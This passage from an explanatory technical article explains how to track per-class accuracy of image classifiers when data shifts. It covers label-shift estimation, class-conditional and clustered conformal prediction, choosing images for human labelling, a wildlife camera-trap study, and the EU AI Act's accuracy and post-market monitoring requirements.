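share of "bear" answers = 0.90 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*).

When the model answers "bear" for 39% of images, *b* must be (0.39 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 40%. For many classes, the same calculation is

true shares = C⁻¹ × shares of the model's answers,

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of the confusion matrix. (*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a version that gives each class's new share divided by its old one.)

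The model's answers have to distinguish the classes, but they don't have to be accurate. The 0.85 in the example is the difference between how often the model answers "bear" for bears and for trucks. For two similar terrier breeds, that difference might be only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of ten points in the estimate. If there is no difference, the matrix has no inverse.

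Suppose that fog makes the model answer "truck" for half of the bears but does not affect trucks. Bears are still 40% of the traffic, but the share of "bear" answers falls to 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 23%. Correcting this share with the old matrix gives an estimate of (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 21% bears. The operator would conclude that the share of bears had fallen by nearly half.

Using this estimate to calculate accuracy compounds the error. The model was right on 93.0% of images before the fog. With 21% bears and the old accuracies, the calculation gives 93.9%, a slight improvement, when the true figure has fallen to 77%. Uneven sensitivity produces this kind of error because the manipulation changes only one column of the matrix. The model's answers alone can't show whether there are fewer bears or the bears have become harder to recognise, so someone has to look at some of the pictures.

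### Sets of labels with a guarantee for each class

A different approach is to have the model return several labels when it is unsure. Conformal prediction makes such sets large enough to contain the right label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Each label gets a score, for example one minus its probability. With *N* labelled calibration images, the operator sorts the scores of their correct labels from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

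*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1) × coverage⌉

as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 images and 90% coverage, that is the 90th score. If it is 0.85, every label with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. A picture with 60% for "wolf", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "fox" would get the set "wolf, dog".

Standard conformal prediction with a 90% target guarantees that coverage only on average over all classes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that on ImageNet the prediction sets contained the right label for 89.8% of images overall, but for only 50.8% of water jugs and 99.2% of flamingos. The photographs were unaltered, so this gap reflects how hard each class is to classify, not how sensitive the model is to image changes.

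Class-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each class, which guarantees coverage for each but needs a lot of data. For 90% coverage, a class with fewer than nine calibration images has no finite threshold, so its label goes into every prediction set. Even with ten images, there is an 11% chance that true coverage is below 80%, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 images, true coverage typically varies by about 4 points.

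Ding and colleagues therefore propose a compromise, clustered conformal prediction. It groups classes whose scores have a similar distribution and calculates one threshold per cluster. In each cell below, the first number is the average distance of the classes from 90% coverage, in points, and the second is the average number of labels in a set. The results are for ImageNet, with one minus the softmax probability as the score:

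| Calibration images per class (average) | One threshold | One per class | One per cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.2; 1.9 | 7.7; 354.4 | 4.9; 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2; 1.9 | 5.4; 23.0 | 3.9; 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3; 1.9 | 3.4; 5.1 | 3.1; 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2; 1.9 | 2.8; 4.2 | 2.8; 2.7 |

With ten images per class, setting a separate threshold for each class produces prediction sets of 354 labels, too large to be useful in practice. Clustering classes keeps the sets small and comes closer to the target coverage than a single threshold, but it guarantees coverage only for each cluster as a whole, and a cluster can mix animals with tools. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also covers grouping classes by a hierarchy of their meanings. It reports that clustering by score gives better prediction sets, while a hierarchy gives more insight.

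Work from 2025 concentrates on rare classes, for which separate thresholds remain noisy (*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, 2025). In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) choose a threshold between the one shared by all classes and the class's own. If these are 0.80 and 0.96, the halfway point is 0.88. The operator can move the threshold between the two to balance smaller prediction sets against more even coverage across classes. Ding and colleagues tested their methods on image collections with 1,081 and 8,142 classes.

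Class-conditional thresholds guarantee coverage for each class separately, so the guarantee still holds when the class mix changes, but not when a class starts to look different. If fog lowers the probability of "bear" below the threshold in many pictures of bears, coverage for bears falls under 90%, and the method doesn't alert the operator. New thresholds would fix this, but calculating them takes labelled pictures of bears in fog.

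### Finding the objects that the model missed

True labels often arrive late or never. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, when true labels were available immediately, an alarm based on them went off soon after precision began to fall. When the labels were a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of 1.7 days each. Outcomes in mental health, the paper's application, can take months or years to become known, and with delays that long the alarm never went off during the simulation.

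People can label pictures sooner, but someone has to choose which ones. A natural way to get enough bears is to check pictures that the model labelled "bear". This measures how often the answer "bear" is right, not how often the model recognises a bear. In the fog example, 10,000 images would contain 4,000 bears and 6,000 trucks:

| | Before fog | In fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bears labelled "bear" | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) |
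| "Bear" answers that are right | 3,600 of 3,900 (92%) | 2,000 of 2,300 (87%) |
| "Truck" answers that are really bears | 400 of 6,100 (7%) | 2,000 of 7,700 (26%) |

Accuracy on bears falls by 40 points, but someone who checks only the "bear" answers sees a fall of 5 points, because the missed bears are among the "truck" answers. Checking both groups of answers and weighting each by its size gives the true accuracy on bears, 50%.

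With 1,000 labels, the missed bears may be spread across hundreds of incorrect predicted labels. The operator can first check images where "bear" was the model's second or third choice, but this won't find those where the model ranked "bear" much lower. Random sampling from all images will eventually include them, so it is worth part of the labelling budget.

Retraining on examples chosen by a drift detector can still leave a class poorly recognised. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) tried this approach on network traffic rather than images, with a program that identifies devices. The detector picked 2.66% of the data for labelling and retraining. For one class, the F1 score, which combines how many of the class's members the program finds with how often it is right when it names that class, still fell from 0.938 to 0.446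 in one period and was 0.389 in the next.

### 546 wildlife cameras

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. They divided each camera's images into periods of about 30 days and tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model trained on biological data. The model chose from a list of the species expected at each camera. Without further training, it was over 90% accurate at 161 cameras but 50–80% accurate at another 162.

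Retraining a model on pictures from the camera it is used with can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues retrained a model on all the labelled pictures up to a given period, then tested it on the next period. For the 20 cameras that they list individually, average accuracy fell from 75.8% without retraining to 53.2% with it, and it fell at every camera. At the worst one, it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. Retraining only a small part of the model and correcting for rare species raised the average to 82.2%, although five of the 20 cameras still did worse than with no retraining.

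They attribute the difficulty to strong imbalance between species and to changes in species and backgrounds between periods. These conditions are bad for label-shift estimation because the class mix and the look of the images change together. The accuracy figures are broken down by camera, so they don't show whether a change of season harmed recognition of some species more than others.

Jeon and colleagues average accuracy over species with equal weight, which partly prevents a rare species' losses from being diluted in the overall score. If one of five species loses 40 points, the score falls by 8 points, however rare the species is. But they evaluate species with fewer than ten pictures in a period separately, because results from so few pictures would be too unstable, and rare species are often the ones ecologists care about most.

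The study also uses only pictures in which a separate program has detected an animal with a confidence above 0.8. This ensures that the pictures show animals, but if the detector misses a fox in the fog, the species model never classifies it and its accuracy score doesn't count the miss. An operator with a similar system should also have people check some of the pictures that the detector rejected.

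### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require providers to report accuracy by object class. For high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices and systems used in education or law enforcement, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifetime. It sets no metric or threshold, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) note. Providers must justify their metrics and document the expected accuracy overall and for relevant persons or groups. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, also conclude that an overall figure isn't enough, but they too are concerned with people rather than object classes. Results by class could still help justify a metric if the system's purpose depends on particular classes.

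Once a system is on sale, the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, again without mentioning classes. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the accuracy requirement. The requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Article 72, which sets out the monitoring duty. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists that duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I, two years before the accuracy requirement applies to them.
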